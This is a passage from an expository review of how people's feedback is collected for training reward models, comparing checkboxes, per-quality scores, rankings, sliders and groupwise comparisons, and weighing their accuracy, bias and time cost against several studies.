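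People probably find it easier to remember what matters when they compare two visible replies than when they think about a decision in general. But even one omission can produce many wrong labels when the system multiplies the data. If a person mentions one of six features and forgets another that mattered, 16 of the 31 possible swaps exchange the forgotten feature. Any of those 16 could have the wrong label, and the system would treat them all as real answers.

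A checkbox reduces this risk because people only have to recognise a feature, not recall it. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that category names helped people list more objectives without lowering their quality. Telling people that important objectives were missing and that they should try harder also helped. A developer who wants free descriptions could therefore add a prompt such as "Did length or tone also matter?", but people may then say yes to features that played no part in their choice.

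### Can giving reasons change the choice?

Psychologists have raised a deeper objection that looking for reasons may change people's preferences. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged strawberry jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams chosen to cover a range of quality. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. The ratings of students who had written about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.11 for students who had explained their taste in jam.

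In a second study, 243 students judged university courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons leads people to notice criteria that are not the best and base their choice on them, and that evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

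The two tasks resemble this section's two interfaces. The relevance checkbox asks for a reason, and Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons ask people to evaluate each attribute. If Wilson and Schooler are right, the checkbox could make people overvalue whatever is easy to name, such as speed or length, and the feature comparisons could weaken their overall preferences.

The jam study has several limitations. Most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have forgotten some flavours and relied on whatever was easy to remember. According to the MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', though five people are too few to prove anything. Students in the study may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. Taste is also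 unusually hard to put into words, at least for people without an expert's vocabulary.

Later researchers often failed to replicate a related claim, that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. This weakens the general idea that thinking harms decisions, but the experiment didn't repeat the jam study's comparison between people who gave reasons and people who gave none.

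Agreement with experts is also the wrong standard for preference learning. A student who loves a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, and a system that chooses her breakfast should learn her taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude doesn't show that reflection did harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. They still expect reflection to have some bad effects, because people often form satisfactory preferences without it. Even a harmless change matters to a developer if people will later use the product without explaining their choices.

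Basu and colleagues asked people to choose before they gave a reason with the relevance checkbox, so the reason couldn't affect that choice. But being asked for a reason could affect later choices, because by the third or fourth question people know they will have to name a feature. They may start to look for a difference they can name, which would also make their answers more consistent. The higher β in the pilot could therefore mean that people compared more carefully, or that they simplified their preferences to fit the list.

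The best evidence against a harmful shift is that participants later preferred the driving style learned with feature questions. But they had just spent 20 questions thinking about driving in terms of the system's features, and they may have judged the test drives the same way.

Peng, Bigham and Wu report how often people changed their minds while explaining a choice. Thirteen of their original participants returned to 106 pairs of screens on which the group had split almost evenly. For each pair, they saw their earlier choice, wrote a short reason for it and could then revise it. They kept 92.7% of their 1,378 choices and changed about 100.

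That suggests writing a reason rarely overturns a choice, even on contested pairs. However, seeing the earlier choice may have encouraged people to defend it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged assistant replies again after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap makes it doubtful that the 92.7% reflects only stable preferences. Peng, Bigham and Wu report no group that reconsidered its choices without writing reasons, so their result can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of reconsidering. It also doesn't show what people would have chosen if they had expected to explain their choices.

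Their participants' reasons did reflect some stable preferences. When the researchers randomly split the requests in half, people who emphasised readability over visual polish in one half usually did so in the other. The median correlation between halves was 0.92 for this preference, 0.84 for simple versus complete screens, and 0.53 for light versus dark colours. But participants needed two to three minutes to write each reason, compared with 15 to 24 seconds for each original choice.

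Morris and colleagues tested more directly whether people know what drives their choices. After the 100 choices, they asked participants how much weight they had given to each attribute, and compared the answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not only inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were also more accurate than decision scientists had predicted.

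These results are consistent with the jam study, since people can know how they chose and still choose differently when asked to explain. The participants also saw a clear list of attributes for each home, which is closer to a relevance checkbox than to tasting jam. But because they reported their weights only at the end, the question couldn't influence their choices. A developer worried about that influence could also collect ordinary comparisons first, then ask once which features mattered and how much.

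## Do separate scores for each quality train better language and image models?

Developers can also ask people to score every reply on each quality, whether or not that quality decided a choice. Nvidia researchers trained a reward model on five such scores, and it did slightly worse than one trained on helpfulness alone. For generated images, separate scores helped only when the researchers knew in advance which qualities mattered. Developers can still use the scores to filter out replies that fall below a set standard, or to let users ask for shorter or simpler answers.

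### From several scores to one reward

The developer can train a separate reward model for each quality, or train one reward model with several outputs, which takes less computation because the outputs share nearly all of it. In either case, the reward model learns to predict people's scores, usually by minimising the squared error. Training the language or image model requires a single reward for each reply, so the developer then combines the predicted scores in a weighted sum.

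Suppose people score two answers from 1 to 5:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A ranks higher with the first pair of weights and B ranks higher with the second, although the scores are the same. The order reverses when correctness gets two thirds of the weight. A developer could therefore collect perfectly accurate scores and still train the system towards the wrong answer.

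The right weights may also change from one question to the next, so a fixed set is at best an average over many kinds of request. Someone asking about a drug dose may accept an unclear answer if it is correct, while someone who wants a poem may not care about correctness at all. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, therefore treats both the relevant qualities and their weights as specific to each comparison.

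Developers can pick the weights by hand, fit them to people's overall judgements, or try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a test. The last two methods need some overall judgement as a target.

### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) made an early case for separate judgements. People struggle to compare two long texts reliably when each has a different mix of faults. If they instead mark the type and location of each error, the system gets feedback on the parts of the text that went wrong.

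Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets score each quality separately, but each score covers the whole reply. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators scored 37,000 samples on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Users of the resulting model could then adjust how wordy and complex its answers were. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used five-point scales from 0 to 4. A reply gets a 4 for helpfulness if it fully matches the spirit of the request, so the helpfulness score is close to an overall verdict.

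Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same replies to find out which train better reward models. Annotators saw a prompt with two replies, scored each reply on all five qualities, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. Filtering left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

The difference between two replies' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, though annotators gave the scores and the preference in immediate succession, which may have made them agree more. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined preference still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences recorded distinctions that the five-step scale missed.

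Wang and colleagues built all their reward models from the same language model. Those trained on ratings learned to predict the scores. Those trained on preferences used one of three versions of the Bradley–Terry penalty, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- The ordinary version ignores m.
- The margin version subtracts m from the predicted reward gap before calculating the penalty, so a stronger preference requires a larger gap.
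- The scaled version multiplies the penalty by m, which is like counting a "much better" pair three times.

If annotators call one reply "much better" than another and the model scores it 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31 in the ordinary version, 2.13 in the margin version and 0.94 in the scaled version. The margin version penalises the model heavily even though the model ranks the two replies correctly.

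The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of almost 3,000 pairs in which one reply counts as better. The score is the average accuracy over four categories, in per cent:

| Training data | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Predict all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Predict helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
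| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Helpfulness, then ordinary | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Helpfulness, then margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Helpfulness, then scaled | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on preferences alone differed by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in the answers.

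The five-quality model scored lower overall, even though the weights for combining its outputs were chosen on RewardBench itself. Wang and colleagues tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each quality, about four million combinations, and kept the one that scored best. One combination used the helpfulness output alone, so learning to predict the other four qualities didn't make the model better at predicting helpfulness, at least by this measure. The five-quality model did score higher on the harder chat pairs, in which both replies are fairly good (85.5 against 84.2).

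The annotators' written reasons may explain why the other scores added so little. A language model checked which qualities each reason discussed, and found helpfulness in 78% of them, correctness in 61%, coherence in 30%, verbosity in 24% and complexity in 8%. If complexity rarely affects which reply people prefer, a reward model gains little from learning to predict complexity scores.

### Better labels, more labels or better training?

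The highest score in the table came from combining ratings with preferences, but several changes contributed to it. The first was switching from the ordinary to the scaled penalty, which raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7 with the same labels.

The second was new information. Training the helpfulness model further on preferences raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. When Wang and colleagues instead converted the old ratings into pairs and trained on those, the score was 92.9, so a second round of training did not help by itself. This doesn't show that preferences were the best thing to add, because the researchers didn't test another set of ratings, which would also have given the model new judgements.

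Converted ratings also did worse than preferences when the researchers used them to train an assistant directly with DPO. Both lowered the assistant's Arena-Hard score, which fell from 55.7 before this training to 52.8 with preferences and 47.7 with converted ratings. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, an AI judge scored one reinforcement learning algorithm's results at 58.6 and another's at 85.0.

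Discarding unreliable labels had a larger effect than combining the formats. The score of 93.7 depended on keeping the three most similar answers for each pair and dropping pairs with wide disagreement. Without either step, the score fell to 92.3. Adding people's written reasons lowered accuracy: a model that learned to write out a reason before naming the better reply scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one that learned only to name it. The reasons were unstructured and the dataset was small, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the more direct questions about features in the previous section.

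None of these differences is large. With about 3,000 test pairs, chance can move a score near 93% by about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose between saved versions of each model, which somewhat inflates all the scores. They later learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. Without those prompts, the best combination scored 93.3 instead of 93.7.

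For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept the graded preference but did not collect a separate score for each quality. Instead, the instructions asked people to consider some of the qualities when reaching their overall verdict. People judging code, for example, had to consider whether it contained enough comments.

Reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results. But the dataset was also more than four times as large, covered more languages and technical subjects, and used specialists for many of the tasks, so the improvement can't be credited to the simpler questions. The researchers had stopped using RewardBench because the best models exceeded 95% and some of its pairs contained clues unrelated to quality. These problems are another reason to give little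 weight to a half-point difference on RewardBench.

### When one impression colours every score

Separate scores also add little if people don't judge the qualities separately. This can happen through the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of individual qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Thorndike in 1920.

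Suppose the person scoring answers A and B gives correctness 80% of the weight. Her overall impression is then 4.4 for A and 4.0 for B. If her scores shift halfway towards that impression, she gives A 4.7 for correctness and 3.2 for clarity, instead of 5 and 2. B still gets 4 for both.

Suppose a developer wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4. B would win by 4.0 to 3.8 if the scores were accurate, but A wins by 4.1 to 4.0 with the scores she recorded. The developer can't simply replace her weights with others, because her weights have already affected the scores.

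Scores that rise and fall together don't prove a halo effect, because a model that writes well may also get more facts right. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one quality while keeping the others fixed. The PRISM dataset shows how closely the scores overlap, but it doesn't vary the qualities separately.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first used sliders to rate how important various qualities were to them, then held conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants placed every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. After the conversation, participants scored their favourite opening answer on seven qualities and rated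 how much each had influenced their choice.

Scores for fluency, factuality and helpfulness were strongly related. Kirk and colleagues calculated this from each participant's average scores, so the relationship may partly come from generous people scoring everything highly. People who scored their favourite answer highly on a quality usually said that quality had influenced their choice, except in the case of safety. Favourites averaged 85 for safety, but its importance as a reason averaged only 72, which suggests that people could call an answer safe without preferring it for that.

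Because participants scored the qualities of only one answer per conversation, the data can't show directly how a difference in factuality or fluency affects the overall rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, worked around this by averaging the scores for each quality across each of the 21 models' answers. The averages for different qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92, so a model that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others.

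The scores still contained some separate information. People who had given a quality high priority in the survey tended to prefer models that other participants had scored highly on that quality. The average strength of this relationship was 0.93 rating points. It fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the scores for a different quality, which would not happen if the scores reflected only a halo effect.

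Longer answers got higher ratings, even though nobody had to score length. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in about 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing people. But among answers to the same message, Chen and colleagues found that length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features they measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points out of 100. People also scored longer answers higher for factuality and for covering several viewpoints, and answers with lists and headings higher for helpfulness and creativity.

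This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the longer answers may have contained more facts. But a developer who trains a model on "factuality" scores could also be training it to write longer answers. Scoring each quality separately doesn't prevent this, because length can affect several scores at once.

AI annotators don't guarantee independent scores either. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had a language model evaluate business models. Adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed them changed the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. The researchers call this a halo effect, although an investor's support could also be real evidence about a business.

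### When the list leaves out what matters

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), Google researchers and their colleagues expected separate scores to improve reward models for image generation, partly because of the earlier results with text. They found the opposite in their first experiment.

The researchers used about 5,000 generated images. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfying it was for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged these ratings. One reward model learned to predict the average directly from the image and its prompt. The others first predicted up to 12 separate scores, including how distorted or photorealistic the image was and whether it contained the objects in the prompt. They then combined these scores in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to the same human ratings.

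The direct model predicted held-out ratings better from the same number of images. Its advantage would be even greater on a fixed budget, because collecting the extra scores would use up part of the budget. But when people compared the images that two of the models ranked highest, they showed no clear preference. The direct model's images got 25.6% of the votes and the two-stage model's got 24.9%, while the rest were "unsure".

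One possible reason is that the separate scores came from AI models and may not match people's judgments of distortion or beauty. Another is that the second stage receives only the 12 scores, so if someone likes an image for its colours and colour isn't on the list, the second stage can't take that into account. The direct model can use anything in the image that predicts the rating.

To find out whether the list was the problem, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a rule they had written themselves. It labelled an image good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The AI scores now matched the target by design, and the researchers could vary the list:

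| Separate scores used in training | Result |
|---|---|
| The three qualities in the rule | Better than the direct model |
| Those three and the other image qualities | Little or no further gain |
| Only qualities that were not in the rule | Much worse |

A model can therefore learn more from separate scores than from a single verdict, but only if the scores cover the qualities that the verdict depends on. The experiment doesn't show that people's tastes depend on so few qualities. When people compared pairs of images, they were unsure which image was more disturbing in 83% of comparisons and which was funnier in 99%. Collecting scores for qualities like these would have cost money and added almost no information.

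Nvidia's five-quality model was less exposed to this problem because one of its scores, helpfulness, was close to an overall judgement. That is a reason to collect an overall judgement alongside any separate scores, since the overall judgement can reflect qualities the list leaves out.

### Asking people for the weights

Developers could also ask users directly how much each quality matters to them. In principle, the same scores could then serve people with different tastes, since only the weight given to each quality would have to change.

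In PRISM's survey, participants on average rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 and fluency at 87. If a developer turned these ratings into weights, each quality would get about half, and answer B would beat answer A. But participants didn't say how much fluency they would give up for a more factual answer. Thirty-three of the participants in Chen and colleagues' analysis gave all seven qualities exactly the same importance.

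Chen and colleagues tested whether these priorities could help predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model fitted to everyone's ratings was right in 65.8% of cases. Adding a person's priorities, combined with the features of the text, lowered this accuracy by 0.23 percentage points. Combining the priorities with the models' average quality scores instead changed it by only 0.02 points. A more flexible model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

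More concrete statements worked slightly better. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and feedback of this kind improved predictions by 0.13 points. The survey had asked about broad qualities before people saw any answers, and had not mentioned length. The people in Morris and colleagues' study described their weights fairly accurately, but they had first made 100 choices between homes with clearly listed attributes.

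Learning each person's weights from their own ratings did no better at predicting which answer they would prefer, because a typical participant had only six conversations. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they valued length, but couldn't estimate them reliably for any one person. They also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training on an individual's own preferences was only slightly better than training on everyone's. With so few answers per person, developers will usually do better to fit one set of weights to many people's overall judgements than to ask each user for their own weights.

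## Is richer feedback worth the extra time and effort?

Richer feedback saves time only if it reduces the number of questions by more than it slows each answer. In the largest study of this trade-off, people who ranked several options took longer over each screen than people who chose between two, and they didn't need fewer screens. Experts who compared whole groups of video clips seemed to teach a simulated robot more in the same time, but only ten took part. Developers can also keep the binary choice and make the options easier to compare. In one experiment where they were easier to compare, people chose more slowly but more accurately.

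### The break-even point

Suppose a system learns as much from 14 slider answers at 12 seconds each as from 20 binary choices at 8 seconds each. The slider answers take 168 seconds and the choices take 160, so asking 30% fewer questions saves no time.

A richer format saves time only if

richer answers needed / choices needed < time per choice / time per richer answer

In the example, the right-hand side is 8/12, or two thirds. The slider would have to do the job in 13 answers or fewer.

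In Wilde and colleagues' main simulation, the system learned more from 10 slider answers than from 20 soft choices, so the slider would have saved time even if each answer had taken twice as long as a soft choice. But the simulated users placed the slider more accurately than real people do, and the real participants found soft choices easier.

Whether richer feedback saves time also depends on how long people spend on the options before they answer. Suppose someone needs 60 seconds to read two long replies, then 2 seconds to choose one or 6 seconds to place a slider. The slider answer takes 66 seconds instead of 62, so it saves time overall if it reduces the number of questions by just over 6%. If they only have to watch clips for 4 seconds, the totals are 10 seconds and 6, and the slider has to reduce the number of questions by more than 40%. Extra detail is therefore easier to justify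 for long texts than for short clips. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators, who judged chatbot replies, estimated that naming an amount of money took them 6–10% longer than choosing, so about 9% fewer questions would be enough to make up for the extra time.

This calculation leaves out the time people need to learn an unfamiliar interface, which matters little to an annotator who works for weeks but a lot to a customer who answers ten questions. It also assumes that people answer the last question as carefully as the first, although a more demanding format may tire them sooner.

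### Measuring information per second

The break-even calculation requires knowing how many answers each format needs, and researchers usually learn this only after training a system on both. They can instead measure how much information each answer contains and divide that by the time the answer takes to give.

Researchers who study recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, took up this problem because websites use different rating scales. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, compared a single "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars and a 100-point slider. They collected 12,847 ratings of films and product reviews from 348 people and measured the time and mental effort each scale required.

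In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) combined information and time in a measure called preference bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Because nobody can observe the preference itself, the researchers have people rate the same film twice. If the mistakes in the two ratings are unrelated, anything the ratings have in common must come from the person's preference. The information that the ratings share, known as their mutual information, therefore can't be larger than the information that one rating contains about the preference:

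I(first rating; second rating) ≤ I(one rating; preference)

Researchers can compute the left-hand side from recorded answers alone. It gives a lower limit for each scale, which they can divide by the average answering time.

The figures below are invented to show how this works, on the assumption that people use every answer equally often and that when they don't repeat an answer, they are equally likely to give any of the others.

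| Scale | Same answer both times | Time per rating | Shared information | Information per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 90% | 3 s | 0.53 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Five stars | 70% | 5 s | 0.84 bits | 0.17 bits |

People are less likely to give the same answer twice with stars than with thumbs, but a star rating still contains almost 60% more information than a thumb. Stars are therefore better if a website can ask each person only ten questions. If the limit is ten minutes of each person's time, thumbs are slightly better because they are quicker to give, though stars would be better here too if a rating took 4 seconds instead of 5.

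Unlike simple repeat agreement, mutual information corrects for answers that people repeat by chance. Someone who gives every film five stars agrees with herself perfectly, but the mutual information is zero because her ratings don't distinguish between films.

The method depends on two assumptions, which Kluver and colleagues call "big". The first is that a person's two ratings are independent apart from the preference behind them. If she remembers her first rating and copies it, the estimate will be too high. The second is that her preference stays the same between the two ratings. If it changes, the estimate will be too low.

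Even when both assumptions hold, the lower limit can be far below the true value. Suppose people choose each side equally often and each answer matches a stable preference 80% of the time, which would explain the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A single answer then contains 0.28 bits about the preference, but the lower limit, which is the information two answers share, is only about 0.10 bits. This gap could be larger for one scale than for another, which would distort a comparison between them.

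Earlier research indicated that coarse rating scales such as thumbs take less time, but Kluver and colleagues found that ratings on these scales provide less predictive value to users, and they conclude that there is a trade-off. The best scale therefore depends on whether a developer is short of people's time or of items for them to rate.

### Six interfaces, 360 people

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six formats with people who were trying to get a result they liked. They wrote the paper in 2022 but published it only in 2026. Half of their 360 participants adjusted summaries of three news articles, and the other half adjusted the colours of three photos. Thirty people used each interface for each task:

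| Interface | What the person does |
|---|---|
| One slider | Rates one option at a time |
| Soft choice | Picks the better of two options or calls them equal |
| Several sliders | Sees several options and rates each on its own slider |
| Strict ranking | Puts several options in order, with no ties |
| Ranking with ties | Puts several options in order and may place some level |
| Ranking with distances | Places several options on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" |

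Every interface also had an "I don't know" answer. After each round, a program called an optimiser used the answers so far to estimate what the person would like, then chose new settings for the summary or the photo. The settings in the first four rounds were nearly random, to give the optimiser some answers to start from. After that, participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

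Rating one option at a time did worst. It took significantly more rounds than soft choice or several sliders, for both texts and photos. With photos, people also spent longer rating one version than choosing between two. White and colleagues had found ratings quicker than choices, but their participants only labeled each clip good or bad.

The comparison between soft choice and ranking with distances matters most for the break-even point, because Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances. They show the average times only in a plot, so the rough figures below are calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models, assuming that they measured time in seconds. The last row multiplies time by rounds.

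| | Texts, soft choice | Texts, ranking with distances | Photos, soft choice | Photos, ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per screen | 40 s | 67 s | 7 s | 22 s |
| Rounds per article or photo | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Total time | 4.6 min | 7.4 min | 1.1 min | 3.3 min |

Ranking with distances took significantly longer per screen, but the small differences in the number of rounds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48 for texts and 0.56 for photos). By these estimates, people spent about 60% longer on each article and almost three times as long on each photo.

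The study may have given richer formats little chance to save rounds. With texts, people stopped after about seven rounds, and the first four were compulsory, so a better format could make a difference in only about three.

Ranking screens also showed more options, apparently four at a time, so Ou and colleagues compare the time per option as well. They conclude that choosing between two options was not significantly faster per option. That is true for texts, at about 19 seconds for soft choice and 18 for ranking with distances. For photos, however, soft choice was significantly faster in their own model, at about 3.4 seconds per option compared with 5.5 for ranking (p < 0.001).

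### Ties and "I don't know"

The clearest benefit of ranking with distances was that it let people express more. They recorded about seven ties per article, compared with about three when they ranked with ties but without distances. They recorded fewer than two with soft choice, but that figure is not directly comparable because soft choice offers two options, which form only one pair, while the four options in a ranking form six.

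People ranking texts answered "I don't know" about six times as often when they couldn't use ties as when they could. This suggests that some people use "I don't know" to say that two options are about equally good. A developer who removes ties to force a decision may get more skipped answers instead. With photos, people answered "I don't know" less often when they ranked with distances than when they used soft choice or either of the other rankings.

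But for soft choice and all three rankings, the optimiser discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. It also seems to have used only the order of the options, not the distances between them, so any improvement in the results would have had to come from people ordering the options more accurately. Ou and colleagues point out that an optimiser designed for distances might do better.

### Did people get better results?

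Extra time could still be worthwhile if people ended up with something they liked more. Ou and colleagues report that ranking with distances did significantly better than every other interface for both texts and photos, but their results table doesn't support this for texts.

They used two measures. For the interfaces with a scale, they used people's ratings of the options. For soft choice and rankings, they used the optimiser's estimate of how much people valued the options. The figures below show how each interface differed from ranking with distances:

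| Interface | Measure | Texts | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slider | People's ratings | −0.078 (p = 0.012) | −0.123 (p < 0.001) |
| Several sliders | People's ratings | −0.042 (p = 0.169) | −0.183 (p < 0.001) |
| Soft choice | Optimiser's estimate | +0.229 (p < 0.001) | −0.170 (p < 0.001) |
| Strict ranking | Optimiser's estimate | −0.007 (p = 0.780) | −0.061 (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties | Optimiser's estimate | −0.024 (p = 0.390) | −0.062 (p = 0.028) |

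The results don't fit the claim that ranking with distances was best for both photos and texts, whichever way the signs are read. If a negative number means that the other interface did worse, ranking with distances won every comparison for photos, but for texts it beat only the single slider and lost to soft choice by a wide margin. If a negative number means that the other interface did better, ranking with distances beat soft choice for texts but lost every comparison for photos.

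The measures are also hard to compare across interfaces. The optimiser's estimate measures what people liked only indirectly, and it may be higher or lower depending on whether the optimiser learns from pairs or from rankings. The two slider interfaces used a different optimiser from the others, and the optimiser for rankings extended the one for soft choice. Ou and colleagues tested the optimisers on artificial problems and found that all beat random search, but this doesn't show that they were equally good. A rating of "Excellent" on a labelled scale also may not mean the same as a position near the end of a slider.

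Participants' own ratings avoid most of these problems. Participants answered four questions about whether the result matched their expectations and whether the AI had improved it. On a scale from 0 to 100, soft choice scored about 69 for texts and 58 for photos, while ranking with distances scored about 65 and 60. Neither difference was significant. Ou and colleagues nevertheless write in one summary that people were more satisfied with list interfaces than with pairs. This mismatch may come partly from ranking with ties, for which they report an average of 73.7 for texts, while their model implies 59.3.

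With photos, people felt they had given clearer feedback when they ranked with distances than when they used soft choice (p < 0.001), but there was no such difference with texts. The study is good evidence against rating one option at a time on a slider when a system has to learn as it goes, but only weak evidence for ranking with distances. Ou and colleagues recommend comparing pairs when people need to decide quickly.

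### Comparing whole groups at once

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave people the same amount of time with each interface in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The new interface arranges all the recent clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar movements next to one another. The person selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group comes closer to what she wants. Lines across the chart show which clips she has already compared and where the system is least certain.

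One comparison between two groups of clips can replace several binary choices. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the system draws five pairs, each with one clip from each group, so that every clip appears at least once. It then labels each pair according to the person's verdict on the groups. When the researchers used all 15 possible pairs instead, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

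Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes with the group interface and 21 minutes choosing between two clips at a time, and the researchers varied the order. Participants followed a written rule that ranked movement first and height second, rather than their own taste, so that the researchers could count mistakes.

| | Choosing between two clips | Comparing groups |
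|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

Participants also produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface. The gain in information was smaller, because that figure counts every pair drawn from a group as a separate preference. Someone who misjudges two groups of five clips adds up to five wrong labels at once. Even when the judgment is right, the five pairs repeat much of the same information.

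In a simulation from the same paper, simulated users who compared groups chosen by the system produced about three times as many preferences as those who chose between pairs (1,209 against 400). With the same number of preferences, comparing groups did worse than choosing between pairs (p = 0.035). A preference from a group comparison was therefore less useful than one from a choice between a pair.

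Developers of language models face a similar problem with rankings. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine replies to each prompt (Shi, 2026, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*). A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. Because these pairs are closely related, the developers processed each prompt's pairs together, which reduced the risk that the model would learn the quirks of individual replies.

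The robot's final reward is a better measure than the number of preferences, and it was 61% higher with the group interface. But the difference could be due to chance, and Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant. The group interface produced the better robot in seven of ten cases. If the interfaces were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven of ten cases about a third of the time.

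Part of any improvement may come from people's freedom to choose what to compare. In the simulation with equal numbers of preferences, users who picked their own groups did better than those who compared the system's suggestions (p < 0.001). But the simulated users knew the true reward of every clip and used it to choose comparisons spread evenly from bad to good. Real people would have to find this range by watching clips.

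Each session also began with 30 minutes of training on both interfaces, which was longer than the feedback period with either one. Experts rated the group interface more efficient and useful, but choosing between two clips was easier. The participant who trained the best robot overall did so with the group interface and called it "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for trained, attentive users with fewer than 200 clips to explore.

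### Which questions feel hardest?

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, studied effort separately from learning. They had 144 people answer four types of question. Half dealt with a simulated moon landing and half with photo captions.

| Type of question | Spacecraft | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate | Land the spacecraft | Write a caption |
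| Judge | Give a landing a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Choose | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Explain | Mark the best part of a landing | Mark the parts of the photo that justify the caption |

Explaining took the longest for both tasks, and participants found it the most frustrating, the most mentally demanding and the hardest to use. Like a relevance checkbox, this type of question asks what made an option good, but people had to find a moment or an area instead of picking a feature from a list. Peng and colleagues' participants also took longer and felt more frustrated when they compared every feature of two mushrooms as well as choosing between them.

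Binary choice was not the easiest format either. With the spacecraft, people took longer to choose between two landings than to rate one with a thumbs up or down or to land the craft themselves. The extra time is unsurprising, since they had to watch two videos to make a choice. They also said choosing took more mental effort than rating, and they were less confident in their choices. With captions, which take only a moment to read, choosing and rating didn't differ significantly in time or mental effort.

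People did not always prefer the type of question that took the least effort. With the spacecraft, they liked demonstrating best, followed by choosing, judging and explaining. With captions, they liked judging best, followed by choosing, demonstrating and explaining. Landing a spacecraft is a game, and some people may have enjoyed it more than giving a thumbs up.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load more objectively. While answering, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. The more a question occupied them, the more slowly they should react. But they reacted fastest when marking parts of a photo, even though they rated this type of question the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that questions that took longer to answer gave people more opportunities to notice the circle. Developers who want to measure effort should therefore not rely on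 a single test.

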